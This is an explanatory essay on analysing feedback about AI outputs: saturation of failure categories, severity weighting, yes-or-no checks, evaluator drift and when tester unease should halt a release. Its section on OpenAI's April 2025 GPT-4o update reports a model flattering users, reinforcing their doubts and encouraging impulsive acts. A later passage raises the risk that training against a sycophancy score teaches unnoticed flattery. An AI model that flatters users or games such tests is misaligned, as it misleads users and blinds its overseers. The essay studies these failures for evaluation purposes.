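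An interview usually covers far more than a comment, so it should take more comments than interviews to reach saturation. *Point of data saturation was assessed using resampling methods in a survey* is closer to the hospital's situation, since it used patients' written answers about the burden of their treatment. The chance that the next patient would raise a new theme was 32% after 30 patients, 24% after 50 and 12% after 100. A random 150 patients raised 92% of the themes in the original study. By that standard, Husain and Shankar's 100 traces are a sensible start but leave a good deal undiscovered.

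No single sample size will suit every project. Squire, Giombi and colleagues (2024) note in *Determining an Appropriate Sample Size for Qualitative Interviews* that researchers have not agreed on a minimum even for interviews. Van Rijnsoever (2017) used simulations in *(I Can’t Get No) Saturation* and found that the necessary sample depends more on how likely each code is to appear than on how many codes there are. Comments on a tool with 40 common faults may therefore reach saturation sooner than comments on a tool with ten rare ones.

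Braun and Clarke, in *To saturate or not to saturate?*, reject the idea of saturation altogether. They argue that themes depend on the researcher's interpretation, so there is no fixed number of them to find. They also complain that researchers often declare saturation without explaining how they recognised it, to make a small sample sound adequate. The first objection is weaker for "wrong dose", which any reader would recognise, than for "unsuitable for patients", where a new analyst might well see something that Leila and Sam missed. The second applies to any team that writes "we reached saturation" without publishing its stopping rule.

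Braun and Clarke also describe a study of 25 interviews in which the researchers fully understood common, concrete issues within nine interviews. The researchers needed 16 to 24 interviews to understand rarer and more abstract issues, and they never fully understood some of these.

This is a serious limitation for safety because a fault can be both rare and dangerous. If one comment in 1,000 reports a dangerous dose, there is only about a 10% chance of seeing such a report in 100 comments. Raising the chance to 95% takes nearly 3,000 comments. Leila and Sam will have stopped long before then, because almost every comment will have fitted their existing categories. Lewis and Sauro warn that usability tests won't uncover every rare but critical problem either. The hospital has to look for dangerous doses deliberately, for instance by comparing every dose in a large sample of letters with the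 recordings.

### The most common complaint about voice assistants

Gan, Held and Yang (2026), in *Putting HUMANS first*, collected enough ratings and comments to test whether the most common complaint is also the most important one. They recruited 776 native English speakers in the United States, and each spoke to one of seven voice assistants for up to ten minutes. Some people chatted freely. Others had a goal, such as planning a week of meals and exercise, or asked the assistant to carry out tasks in a simulated calendar, shop or travel service.

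Afterwards, they rated the assistant from 1 to 6 for overall satisfaction, understanding of speech, naturalness, response quality and effectiveness at the task. They were also asked to explain their ratings in writing and could add a spoken recording. Of the 776 people, 741 left feedback, and 621 of those expressed some dissatisfaction or suggested an improvement.

GPT-5.2 did all the sorting. It decided which feedback contained a complaint and summarised each complaint in a sentence or two. It then read all 621 summaries at once, proposed 25 failure categories, and assigned each summary to one or more of them. Gan and colleagues report no check of the results by people, so nobody knows how many complaints it missed or put in the wrong category. These are some of the categories:

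| Complaint | People | Share of the 621 who complained | Share of all 776 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotic or unnatural speech | 266 | 42.8% | 34.3% |
| Failure to carry out the task | 147 | 23.7% | 18.9% |
| Slow responses | 143 | 23.0% | 18.4% |
| Stilted conversation | 117 | 18.8% | 15.1% |
| Too much detail | 107 | 17.2% | 13.8% |
| Poor speech recognition | 54 | 8.7% | 7.0% |
| Incorrect or unreliable information | 29 | 4.7% | 3.7% |
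| Unintended or premature actions | 4 | 0.6% | 0.5% |

As in the *Remote Labor Index*, the categories overlap, so adding them up can count the same person more than once. Gan and colleagues write at one point that naturalness, conciseness and appropriate formality drive 78.9% of dissatisfaction. That figure comes from adding 266 complaints about robotic speech, 117 about stilted conversation and 107 about excessive detail, then dividing the total of 490 by 621 people. But many people made more than one of these complaints. Gan and colleagues also give the correct share of people who made at least one, which is 56.7% (352 people).

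The form encouraged people to find fault. A notice above the rating scale told them to be critical, described most voice assistants as good but imperfect, and advised them to rate mostly from 2 to 5. This probably increased the number of mild complaints. One comment under robotic speech is just a wish for "a little side chatter". The form also asked for a rating of naturalness, which may have led to comments on the voice that people wouldn't otherwise have made.

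The frequency of a complaint is a poor guide to its importance. Robotic speech was by far the most common complaint, yet naturalness had the weakest correlation with overall satisfaction of the four specific ratings, at 0.626. The correlation was 0.669 for understanding, 0.773 for response quality and 0.781 for effectiveness at the task. People were often fairly satisfied with an assistant that sounded unnatural, but less often with one that hadn't done what they asked.

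Two assistants had the highest share of a particular complaint but still scored well for satisfaction. One, which combined GPT-4o-mini with separate programs for recognising and producing speech, came third of the seven with an average of 4.51, although 50.6% of the people who complained about it mentioned robotic speech. GPT-4o-mini-audio, which produces speech itself, had a lower share of these complaints (40.2%) but averaged only 3.69. People who complained about it were much more likely to mention an inconsistent voice or language (30.9%, compared with 6.2% for the first assistant). The most popular assistant, GPT-4o-audio, averaged 4.98 although it had the highest share of complaints about slowness.

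A robotic voice is easy to notice because people hear it in every sentence, while a failed booking may happen only once. That could explain why so many people mentioned the voice even if it mattered less to them.

Developers still have reason to pay attention to the voice. The correlation of 0.626 is fairly strong, and it may understate the voice's effect. Five of the seven assistants used the same synthetic voice, and a fault that affects nearly everyone can lower all the ratings without explaining why some people were more satisfied than others. When Gan and colleagues compared the seven assistants' average ratings instead of individual conversations, satisfaction had a correlation of 0.970 with naturalness and 0.957 with effectiveness, although seven averages are too few to make much of that difference.

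Task success doesn't fully explain satisfaction either. In the simulated services, GPT-4o-mini-audio completed 55.7% of the required steps and Qwen3-Omni 36.6%, but people were slightly more satisfied with Qwen3-Omni. *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution* (2026) examined about 5,000 rated conversations with assistants that guide people through manual tasks. Of 39 features, progress through the task had the strongest positive correlation with ratings, but it was only 0.26.

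Satisfaction is also an incomplete measure of a problem's importance. Unintended or premature actions were the rarest complaint in Gan and colleagues' study, with four cases. An unwanted order in a simulated shop costs nothing, so participants had little reason to be upset by one. In real use, an assistant that buys the wrong flight or sends a private message too early could do much more harm than one with a monotonous voice.

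### Judging severity

Developers therefore need to rate how serious each fault is as well as how often it occurs. A severity scale is easier to apply if its levels describe consequences. The hospital might use these:

| Severity | Consequence |
|---|---|
| 1 | The fault irritates the reader. |
| 2 | It costs the reader time. |
| 3 | It could delay treatment or make it less effective. |
| 4 | It could cause serious injury or death. |

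The same fault can have different consequences. In Lewis and Sauro's party example, one guest trips and recovers, while another trips and breaks her ankle. A wrong dose might have no effect if the medicine is a skin cream but could kill if it is a blood thinner. The hospital could split a category like wrong doses by type of medicine, or record both the usual consequence and the worst plausible one.

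Experienced evaluators often disagree about severity. Jacobsen and colleagues asked each of their four evaluators to choose the ten most severe of the 93 problems they had found between them. No problem appeared on all four lists, and only 11 appeared on more than one.

*Problem Prioritization in Usability Evaluation* found that evaluators' ratings of a problem's impact and persistence correlated only weakly with the number of evaluators who reported it. The article suggests that evaluators may be unreliable judges of severity, or that different evaluators may represent different groups of users. For example, an unexplained abbreviation in a letter might seem trivial to a specialist but frighten a patient, and averaging their ratings would hide that difference.

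The hospital should have several people, including a family doctor, a pharmacist and a patient, rate severity separately and then discuss large differences. They should rate each problem before seeing how many people complained about it. Someone who knows that 300 doctors complained about wordiness may rate it as more serious for that reason, and the hospital would then be counting frequency twice.

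### Combining frequency and severity

The simplest way to combine the two is to multiply them. Suppose the hospital has estimated the prevalence of three faults by checking 1,000 letters. The table multiplies each prevalence first by the severity level and then by a harm weight, which is 1 for severity 1, 10 for severity 2, 100 for severity 3 and 1,000 for severity 4:

| Fault | Letters per 1,000 | Severity | Letters × severity | Harm weight | Letters × harm weight |
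|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous dose | 2 | 4 | 8 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Treatment plan hard to find | 80 | 2 | 160 | 10 | 800 |
| Wordy phrasing | 300 | 1 | 300 | 1 | 300 |

Multiplying each problem's frequency by its severity level puts wordy phrasing first and the dangerous dose a distant last. Using the harm weights instead reverses the order. The severity levels only rank consequences from 1 to 4, so multiplying by them treats a dangerous dose as just four times as bad as a wordy sentence, and nobody at the hospital believes the difference is that small.

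Choosing the weights also takes judgement, but at least that judgement is stated openly. The hospital can ask how many wordy letters it would tolerate to prevent one dangerous dose. A rough answer is enough, because the dangerous dose stays at the top with any weight above 400. At exactly 400, its score would be 2 × 400 = 800, the same as the treatment plan's.

*Problem Prioritization in Usability Evaluation* suggests another way to draw designers' attention to severe problems: showing how much of the total severity a team can remove by fixing the worst ones. It calls this halving the severity sum. For the hospital, the last column adds up to 3,100. Fixing the dangerous doses would remove 2,000 of that, well over half, while fixing all the wordy phrasing would remove less than a tenth.

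Even with sensible weights, the products look more precise than they are. Two dangerous doses in 1,000 letters are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.2 to 7 per 1,000. The product of 2,000 could therefore be as low as 240, which would rank the dangerous dose last, or as high as 7,200. If the hospital had found no dangerous doses, the product would be zero however severe the fault. But the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3 per 1,000 in that case, so the product could be as high as 3,000, and the hospital would be wrong to drop the fault from its list.

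Multiplying frequency by severity also implies that enough small irritations can outweigh a death. If a dangerous dose has 1,000 times the weight of a wordy letter, two dangerous doses count as much as 2,000 wordy letters. Many doctors would reasonably reject that comparison at any weight, because a fatal overdose is irreversible, while wordy letters are something family doctors can tolerate.

The hospital can avoid the problem by putting every confirmed fault of severity 4 at the top, however rare, and then ranking the faults within each level by prevalence. This needs no weights, but the ranking then depends heavily on who assigns level 4. A doctor who wants a fault fixed quickly can usually think of a way it might kill somebody, so the hospital could require a second person to agree that the danger is realistic.

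Whichever method it uses, the hospital also has to consider which faults remain after doctors review the letters. In the earlier example, wrong dates and missing allergies each affected 40 letters in 1,000, and doctors reported 36 of the wrong dates but only 12 of the missing allergies. If doctors correct every fault they report and miss the rest, 4 letters with a wrong date and 28 with a missing allergy would reach family doctors. Missing allergies, the more dangerous fault, would be seven times as common as wrong dates in the letters sent, despite drawing a third as many comments.

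## From a reported problem to a fix or a halted release

Developers can have a ranked list of confirmed faults and still not know what to change. For *Results-Actionability Gap*, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who work on products that use language models, and 17 of them had trouble turning evaluation results into improvements. One team had asked a range of people to try its chatbot, and a young Black woman found it "really patronizing". The team hadn't noticed this and took her complaint seriously, but didn't know whether to change the chatbot's tone, its persona, the length of its answers or the way it led the conversation.

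Scores were no easier to act on. Another interviewee pointed out that a score of 4.6 out of 10 is very hard to improve if nobody knows what caused it.

### What a usable finding contains

The hospital doctor who had stopped ramipril complained that the letter still listed it as a current medicine. Before anyone changes the letter tool, an analyst could expand that comment into a finding like this:

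| Part of the finding | Example |
|---|---|
| Fault | The letter lists a medicine as current although the doctor stopped it during the appointment. |
| Example outputs | The ramipril letter and six others, each with the matching part of the recording |
| Estimated prevalence | 6 of 200 randomly chosen letters, or 3% (the true figure is probably between 1% and 6%) |
| Severity | 3 for most medicines, 4 for a few such as blood thinners |
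| Suspected cause | The tool copies the medicines from the patient's file, which still shows the old list. |
| Test of a repair | New letters for 50 recordings in which a doctor stops a medicine and 50 in which the medicines stay the same |

At this stage, the developers only suspect the cause. To test it, they can correct the medicines in the seven patients' files and generate the letters again. If the new letters are right, the old file probably caused the fault. They should also generate a few letters from the uncorrected files, because a language model can produce a different letter each time and the fault might have disappeared without the correction.

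Causes aren't always this easy to isolate. One person interviewed by van der Maden and colleagues described faults caused by a combination of six components, none of which is clearly wrong on its own. Developers can sometimes repair such a fault without fully understanding it, for instance by making the tool compare its finished letter with the recording. They then depend even more on a good test of the repair.

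The test includes 50 recordings without a change because a crude repair could make the tool drop medicines that patients still need. The other 50 test whether the original fault is gone. Suppose doctors stopped a medicine in 20 of the 200 appointments, so the tool's error rate on those letters was 6 in 20, or 30%. If the repaired tool got all 50 letters right, that would be strong evidence of an improvement, although by the rule of three the fault could still affect up to about 6% of such letters.

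### Fix, check, rubric or wait

Developers can respond to a finding in four ways. One is to fix the fault directly, which is enough when they know the cause and the fault is unlikely to return, as with a misspelled hospital name in a letter template.

An automatic check makes sense when a later update could bring the fault back and a program or an LLM judge can recognise it. Each check takes work to write and maintain, so developers need to be selective. Husain and Shankar recommend choosing checks using the categories from their coding method.

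Some faults need a person to recognise them. Whether a sentence blames the patient depends on context and tone, so the hospital could add a question about blame to the rubric doctors use to review letters. If an LLM judge's answers to that question later match the doctors' answers closely, it can take over part of the reviewing.

The remaining choice is to keep watching, which suits faults that are mild, rare or still poorly understood. It can also be an excuse to do nothing. One of van der Maden and colleagues' interviewees had asked what the team would do if the source documents supported only half of an answer's content, and the best reply they got was "we'll monitor for trends". Nobody would say whether a bad enough score would lead the company to withdraw the product. Watching is more credible if the team decides in advance who is responsible, when they will review the results and what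 number would lead them to act. For example, the hospital might decide to act on unexplained abbreviations if they appear in more than 10 of the next 500 randomly chosen letters.

These responses can be combined. The hospital should repair the stopped-medicine fault now and add a check, so that an update in six months doesn't undo the repair without anyone noticing.

### GDPval from comments to repair

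OpenAI went through the whole process with GDPval and published the results in September 2025. Patwardhan and colleagues knew from the experts' written justifications that GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting. They had given each loss one label, or none if the reason was unclear, so a report with both an ugly layout and a wrong total counted under one heading at most.

Patwardhan and colleagues also measured severity. Other experts reviewed a sample of GPT-5's losing work and rated about 29% of it as bad or worse, including roughly 3% as catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. They considered about half usable but weaker than the human's work. In the remaining 23% of cases, they disagreed with the original verdict and thought GPT-5's work was better. The ratings aren't broken down by the reason for losing, so formatting may have had little to do with the catastrophic 3%.

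The fix was about a page of extra instructions. GPT-5 had to convert every document and slide into an image, check each image for text that was cut off, overlapping or hard to read, and run a program to find blank pages. If it found a problem, it had to fix it and start the checks again. The instructions also banned a type of hyphen that some computers can't display properly and that was probably a source of the black squares in many of GPT-5's PDFs.

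| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| PDFs with black squares | Over half | None |
| PowerPoint files with serious formatting errors | 86% | 64% |
| Cases in which GPT-5 inspected its work visually | 15% | 97% |
| Win rate | | 5 percentage points higher |

The third row strengthens the explanation because it shows that GPT-5 followed the new instructions. But nearly two-thirds of the PowerPoint files still had serious errors, so GPT-5 must often have looked at a bad slide and either missed the problem or failed to fix it. Black squares were easier to eliminate, perhaps because a single rule removed most of them.

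The cause of the higher win rate is less clear. In the same round of improvements, Patwardhan and colleagues also let GPT-5 download material from the internet, had it produce four versions of each piece of work, and used another copy of GPT-5 to pick the best. They credit the new instructions with the 5-point increase, but choosing the best of four could have raised the win rate even with the old instructions. Testing each change separately would show which ones raised it.

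The results also don't show that GPT-5 became better at anything except formatting. One of the new instructions told it to match each part of the request to a part of the finished work, which might have reduced failures to follow instructions. But the published results don't include figures for those failures, wrong calculations or invented data after the change. Better formatting might even have made the experts more forgiving of such mistakes, just as ugly files could have made the GDPval team's graders harsher on content. To find out what else changed, OpenAI would need to collect new written justifications and code them in the same way as the old ones.

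A simple program can now count black squares, so experts are no longer needed to find them. The comments were useful because they showed OpenAI that formatting was making GPT-5 lose so many comparisons.

### Turning a category into a yes-or-no check

Most failure categories are broader than "black squares" and have to be narrowed before anyone can check for them. "Does the letter include all the important information?" is a poor check because Leila and Sam would disagree about what is important. "Does the letter correctly report every change of medicine that the doctor mentions?" is better because anyone with the recording can answer it.

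The pass rate for this question should count only appointments in which the doctor stopped a medicine, because a letter passes automatically if the doctor changed nothing. In the earlier example, 194 of the 200 letters would pass (97%), but only 14 of the 20 letters from appointments in which a doctor stopped a medicine would pass (70%).

Zhou, Giorgi and colleagues (2025), in *From Feedback to Checklists*, used language models to write such checks from comments. They started with about 22,000 real appointments, each with an AI-written medical note that clinicians had commented on and rated from one to five stars. A model read the comments in batches and proposed questions whose answer should be "yes" for a good note. The researchers then merged duplicate questions and removed those that didn't apply to every appointment.

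They then tested whether an LLM judge could apply each question. For every question, they took ten good notes that passed it and had them rewritten so that they should fail. If the judge failed fewer than 70% of the rewritten notes, they dropped the question. They kept 25 questions.

For comparison, a model wrote ten questions without seeing any comments. Those ten already touched on 97.8% of the clinicians' comments, and the 25 questions raised this only to 98.8%. A good model can apparently identify in general terms what makes a medical note useful. But when the researchers damaged good notes by repeating a sentence or scrambling the text, the notes' scores fell significantly on the 25 questions and not on the ten. The notes clinicians preferred also scored significantly higher than the ones they rejected only on the 25 questions. Some of that advantage may come from having more questions,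 so a comparison between lists of equal length would be fairer.

The notes in the 70% test had all passed before the rewriting, so that test can't show how often a check fails a good note. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) presents EvalGen, a tool that measures both kinds of mistake. It suggests criteria, writes several possible checks for each one, and has the user mark some outputs as good or bad. Some checks are short programs, which suit criteria like word count, and others are instructions for an LLM judge, which suit criteria like tone. EvalGen then searches for checks with high coverage (they fail most of the bad outputs) and a low false failure rate (they fail few of the good ones).

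Suppose the hospital's doctors mark 20 of 100 letters as bad and 80 as good. A check that fails 18 of the bad letters has 90% coverage. If it also fails 12 of the good ones, its false failure rate is 15%, which is within the 20% limit that EvalGen used. But 12 of the 30 letters it fails are good. If the developers have to investigate every failed letter, they may soon start ignoring the check.

A check can also match one person's criterion and miss another's, even if both used the same words. In the study, people tested a model that picked out names from tweets, and all of them wanted no hashtags in the results. One participant meant that the model should ignore "#Nike", while another wanted it to return "Nike" without the symbol. EvalGen gave both a program that looked for the symbol. This was right for the second participant but would have accepted "Nike", which the first considered wrong.

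Comments can supply test cases as well as questions. OpenAI keeps conversations in which users of its earlier models reported factual errors, and tests new models on them. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an account of safety tests for an August update to ChatGPT, GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer factual errors on these conversations than GPT-5.5 Instant. The set can include only errors that users noticed, so OpenAI also tests models on other prompts, including difficult medical, legal and financial ones.

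### Why evaluators' criteria shift

Shankar and colleagues tried EvalGen with nine people who build products with language models. Most settled on criteria before grading outputs, and several changed their criteria while they graded. The study introduced the term "criteria drift" for this. One participant said "it's hard to know until you see it". People need criteria to judge outputs, but they also need to see outputs to work out their criteria.

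Some participants added a criterion after seeing a kind of fault they hadn't expected, and others reinterpreted a criterion they already had. Two people first required every name the model picked out to be a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs they wanted to accept those in which most names were. One of these two twice marked an output as bad only to be consistent with earlier grades.

Participants who add a criterion for a newly discovered fault have learned something. Relaxing a criterion from "all" to "most" is harder to assess, because the original rule may have been unreasonable or the participants may have got used to a model that kept breaking it. A hospital that relaxes its rules in this way could record higher scores for its letters every month even if the letters don't improve.

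The study was small, and each person spent about an hour on a task that wasn't their own. In *Who's Keeping Score?*, Chopra, Shankar and colleagues (2026) later watched 12 experienced users of LLM judges refine scores for tasks such as sorting patients by urgency and screening job applicants. These users also discovered their criteria gradually, and one wondered whether the list would ever be complete. Shankar worked on both studies, so the second isn't fully independent.

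Practice doesn't necessarily make evaluators more accurate. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people rating chatbot answers grew more familiar with the criteria each round, but their judgements didn't clearly improve, and some still gave positive ratings alongside negative comments.

Ratings can also change even when raters weigh the criteria in much the same way. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had 63 scientists rate research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. The researchers included one idea in both rounds without telling the scientists. Its average rating rose by 0.44 points on a scale from 0 to 10, which could be chance. Individual ratings varied so much that a change of less than about 4.4 points couldn't reliably be taken as a real change of mind. The scientists gave much the same weight to originality,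 clarity and the other criteria in both rounds.

Between rounds, the researchers had tuned an AI system to the first set of ratings and used it to choose new ideas. Any apparent gain disappeared once they corrected for the change in ratings of the repeated idea. The hospital could make the same correction by including the same 20 old letters in every round of reviews. If the ratings of those letters rise too, the doctors have become more lenient and the tool may not have improved.

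### How a check can go blind

A check that has worked well for a year can stop being informative, usually because models start to pass it nearly every time. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company's recent models were close to perfect on its standard test for forbidden content, so the test no longer showed small changes in safety. OpenAI introduced a harder test based on real conversations. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) announced that the company would stop using two tests for hidden malicious instructions for the same reason. Such tests can still catch a model that gets worse, but they can't show which of two good models is safer or reveal a fault they never covered.

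Changes to an LLM judge can also distort the results. *Who Drifted* (2026) simulates this by giving the same judge stricter instructions, including one to choose the lower of two scores when either could apply. A developer who didn't know about the new instructions could easily mistake the lower scores for a worse product. The hospital can guard against this by keeping 50 old letters and rescoring them whenever the judge or its instructions change. Because the letters don't change, any consistent shift in their scores must come from the judge.

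Adding more LLM judges does not reliably solve this. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, warns that models that check one another can become consistent while moving away from human judgement, for example by rewarding fluency over accuracy. People therefore need to keep reading some of the outputs that pass every check, with an open comment box where they can report faults that no check covers.

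### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that, besides flattering people, the updated model reinforced their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

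Before the release, the update did well on most of OpenAI's automatic tests, including those of behaviour, and in a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like it. OpenAI also had experienced staff talk to the model at length, which it calls a "vibe check". Some of these testers were concerned about a change in tone and style, and some reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly named sycophancy.

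OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the favourable numbers, and it released the update. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday something was clearly wrong, and that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI later described the release as "the wrong call".

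The user trial was badly suited to finding this fault. OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial on its own. One of them trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers, and the trial then measured success partly by the same kind of ratings. A model that has learned to please people will probably do well in a trial that measures whether they are pleased. Similarly, students gave ChatGPT a 4 for conversations that contained false citations.

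A better score would have exposed the problem, but OpenAI's release process included no test for sycophancy, even though the company had discussed the risk in GPT-4o before and its researchers were studying related behaviour. The testers' remarks could have led to such a test. "Slightly off" is as vague as the project manager's "a bit off in places" and lacks nearly everything a usable finding needs. But someone could have asked the testers for the conversations that had bothered them, read 50 of those alongside the old model's replies, and looked for what had changed. Once someone had described the change as "too eager to please", counting such replies would have been fairly easy.

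That is much easier to see in hindsight. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, estimates that OpenAI checks perhaps hundreds of signals before a release, and that most of them supported this one. He argues that AI researchers build their careers on improving measurable results, so trusting a gut feeling over those results seems risky. He also notes that models often seem odd, and that it can be very hard to work out why. If testers have felt uneasy about many models that turned out fine, OpenAI's decision was more reasonable than the outcome suggests.

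### What OpenAI promised and what it did

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process and to give more weight to hands-on testing. It said that problems with a model's behaviour could block a release, even if testers' impressions were the only evidence of them and user trials looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early and to publish known limitations with each update.

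OpenAI kept its promise to test for sycophancy, at least for its next major model. In August 2025, it published sycophancy scores of 0.145 for GPT-4o and 0.052 for the standard version of GPT-5, where lower is better. In early trials with real users, sycophantic replies were less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o, by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

However, OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward while training GPT-5. If the published test measures sycophancy in the same way, a good result may partly mean that GPT-5 learned to avoid what the test detects. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a critical review of the release, welcomes the reduction in sycophancy but warns that training against visible flattery could eventually produce flattery that people don't notice. Human readers could check for this in a blind comparison of replies that the automatic test scores as equally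 free of sycophancy.

OpenAI then extended its tests to related problems. Its October 2025 *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced a test for emotional reliance, an unhealthy attachment to the chatbot, as part of work with more than 170 mental health experts. With GPT-5.1, OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health to its standard safety review before release. It has also published some of its models' limitations. For example, VentureBeat reports that GPT-5.3 Instant still sounded stilted in Korean and Japanese.

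The August 2026 report on GPT-5.6 includes emotional reliance but has no separate section on sycophancy. OpenAI may still test for it without publishing the results, but outsiders can't follow OpenAI's progress on sycophancy from that report.

The same report describes another conflict between sources of evidence. In simulated conversations about self-harm, 90.1% of GPT-5.6 Sol's replies complied with OpenAI's safety rules, a statistically significant drop from 96.7% for the previous model. OpenAI released the model anyway because it had seen no increase in undesirable replies in trials with real users, and promised to investigate the difference. These trials were better than the evidence in April 2025 because they looked for harmful replies instead of asking whether people liked the model. The simulated conversations were also deliberately difficult. But conversations about self-harm are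 rare, and the report doesn't give the number in the trials, so readers can't tell how large an increase the trials could have missed.

OpenAI now stops some work because of a model's behaviour. Before its staff could use GPT-6 Astra widely, the model had to pass new alignment tests, which check whether it stays within its instructions and permissions. OpenAI introduced these tests after a security incident and because of the model's hacking ability, so they aren't clearly a result of the 2025 promises. They also check behaviour directly rather than record testers' impressions. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a tester's uneasy remark has ever stopped a release, because OpenAI's safety reports describe the models it released.

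### When comments should stop a release

If a tester reports a dangerous dose and the recording confirms it, the hospital shouldn't release the update until it has repaired the fault. The decision is harder when a tester expresses unease that nobody can confirm yet. Whether to hold the release then depends on how often testers are right and on the consequences of a delay.

Suppose 10% of a company's updates are bad. Testers flag 80% of the bad ones, but also 20% of the good ones. Out of 100 updates, the numbers would be:

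| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad updates | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Good updates | 18 | 72 | 90 |
| Total | 26 | 74 | 100 |

Of the 26 flagged updates, 8 are bad, or about 31%, so most flags are false alarms even though these testers are quite good. But a flag raises the chance that an update is bad from 10% to 31%, while the absence of a flag lowers it to 2 in 74, or about 3%.

A 31% chance of a bad update doesn't settle the matter without the costs. Suppose a delay always gives the developers enough time to find and repair the fault. Delaying is then the cheaper choice if:

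chance that the update is bad × harm from a bad release > cost of the delay

Delaying a flagged update is worthwhile if the harm from a bad release would be more than 26/8 = 3.25 times the cost of the delay. Say a week's delay costs €20,000. If a bad release would do €200,000 of harm, releasing a flagged update has an expected cost of about €62,000, so the company should wait. If a bad release would do only €50,000 of harm, the expected cost is about €15,000, so the company should release it.

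For an update without a flag, the harm would have to exceed 74/2 = 37 times the cost of the delay. Testers' comments therefore affect the decision only when the harm is between 3.25 and 37 times that cost. Below this range, the company should release even flagged updates, and above it, the company should examine every update for another week.

Vague comments weaken the case for waiting, because the developers may spend the week looking and find nothing. If they would find the fault only half the time, a delay prevents half the expected harm, so the harm must be 6.5 times the loss from the delay, rather than 3.25 times, to justify waiting. A delay is more worthwhile when a tester supplies three bad conversations than when a tester writes "feels off", even if both are equally likely to be right.

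The result also depends heavily on the assumed rates. If only 2% of updates are bad, a flagged update has about an 8% chance of being bad. If 10% are bad but testers flag half of the good ones, the chance is 15%. If two testers judge independently and both flag an update, the chance rises to 64%. In practice, testers talk to each other and have similar tastes, so the true figure would be lower.

Money is a poor measure of some harms. OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o in about a day, but it couldn't undo an impulsive decision that the model had encouraged. A company can limit such harm by releasing an update to a few users first, as OpenAI did, but only if it looks for the right thing during the trial. OpenAI has since developed a way to estimate, before any user sees a new model, how common some faults will be. It ran GPT-5.4 Thinking on recent user conversations and calculated how often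 the model's replies would break the rules. OpenAI acknowledges that real use changes over time and is hard to recreate.

Companies seldom publish the rates that this calculation needs. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update describes one update that testers flagged and that turned out badly. The company had released five major updates to the model in about a year, but it doesn't report how many of the others had also made testers uneasy. The 80% and 20% in the example are invented, and nobody outside the company can replace them with real figures.

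A company could collect its own figures by recording, before each release, what each tester thought of the update and whether they would release it, then adding what happened afterwards. A reliable estimate would take years, since 20 updates would include only about two bad ones. The company would also have no outcomes for the updates it stopped, unless it kept investigating them until it knew whether the testers were right.

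It would be quicker to test the testers on unidentified old versions of the model, including some that the company had to withdraw and some that caused no trouble. A famous failure like the April 2025 GPT-4o would be too easy to recognise, but most companies have less well-known ones. The testers' unease is a good reason to delay a release if they flag the withdrawn versions much more often than the others, but not if they complain equally often about both.
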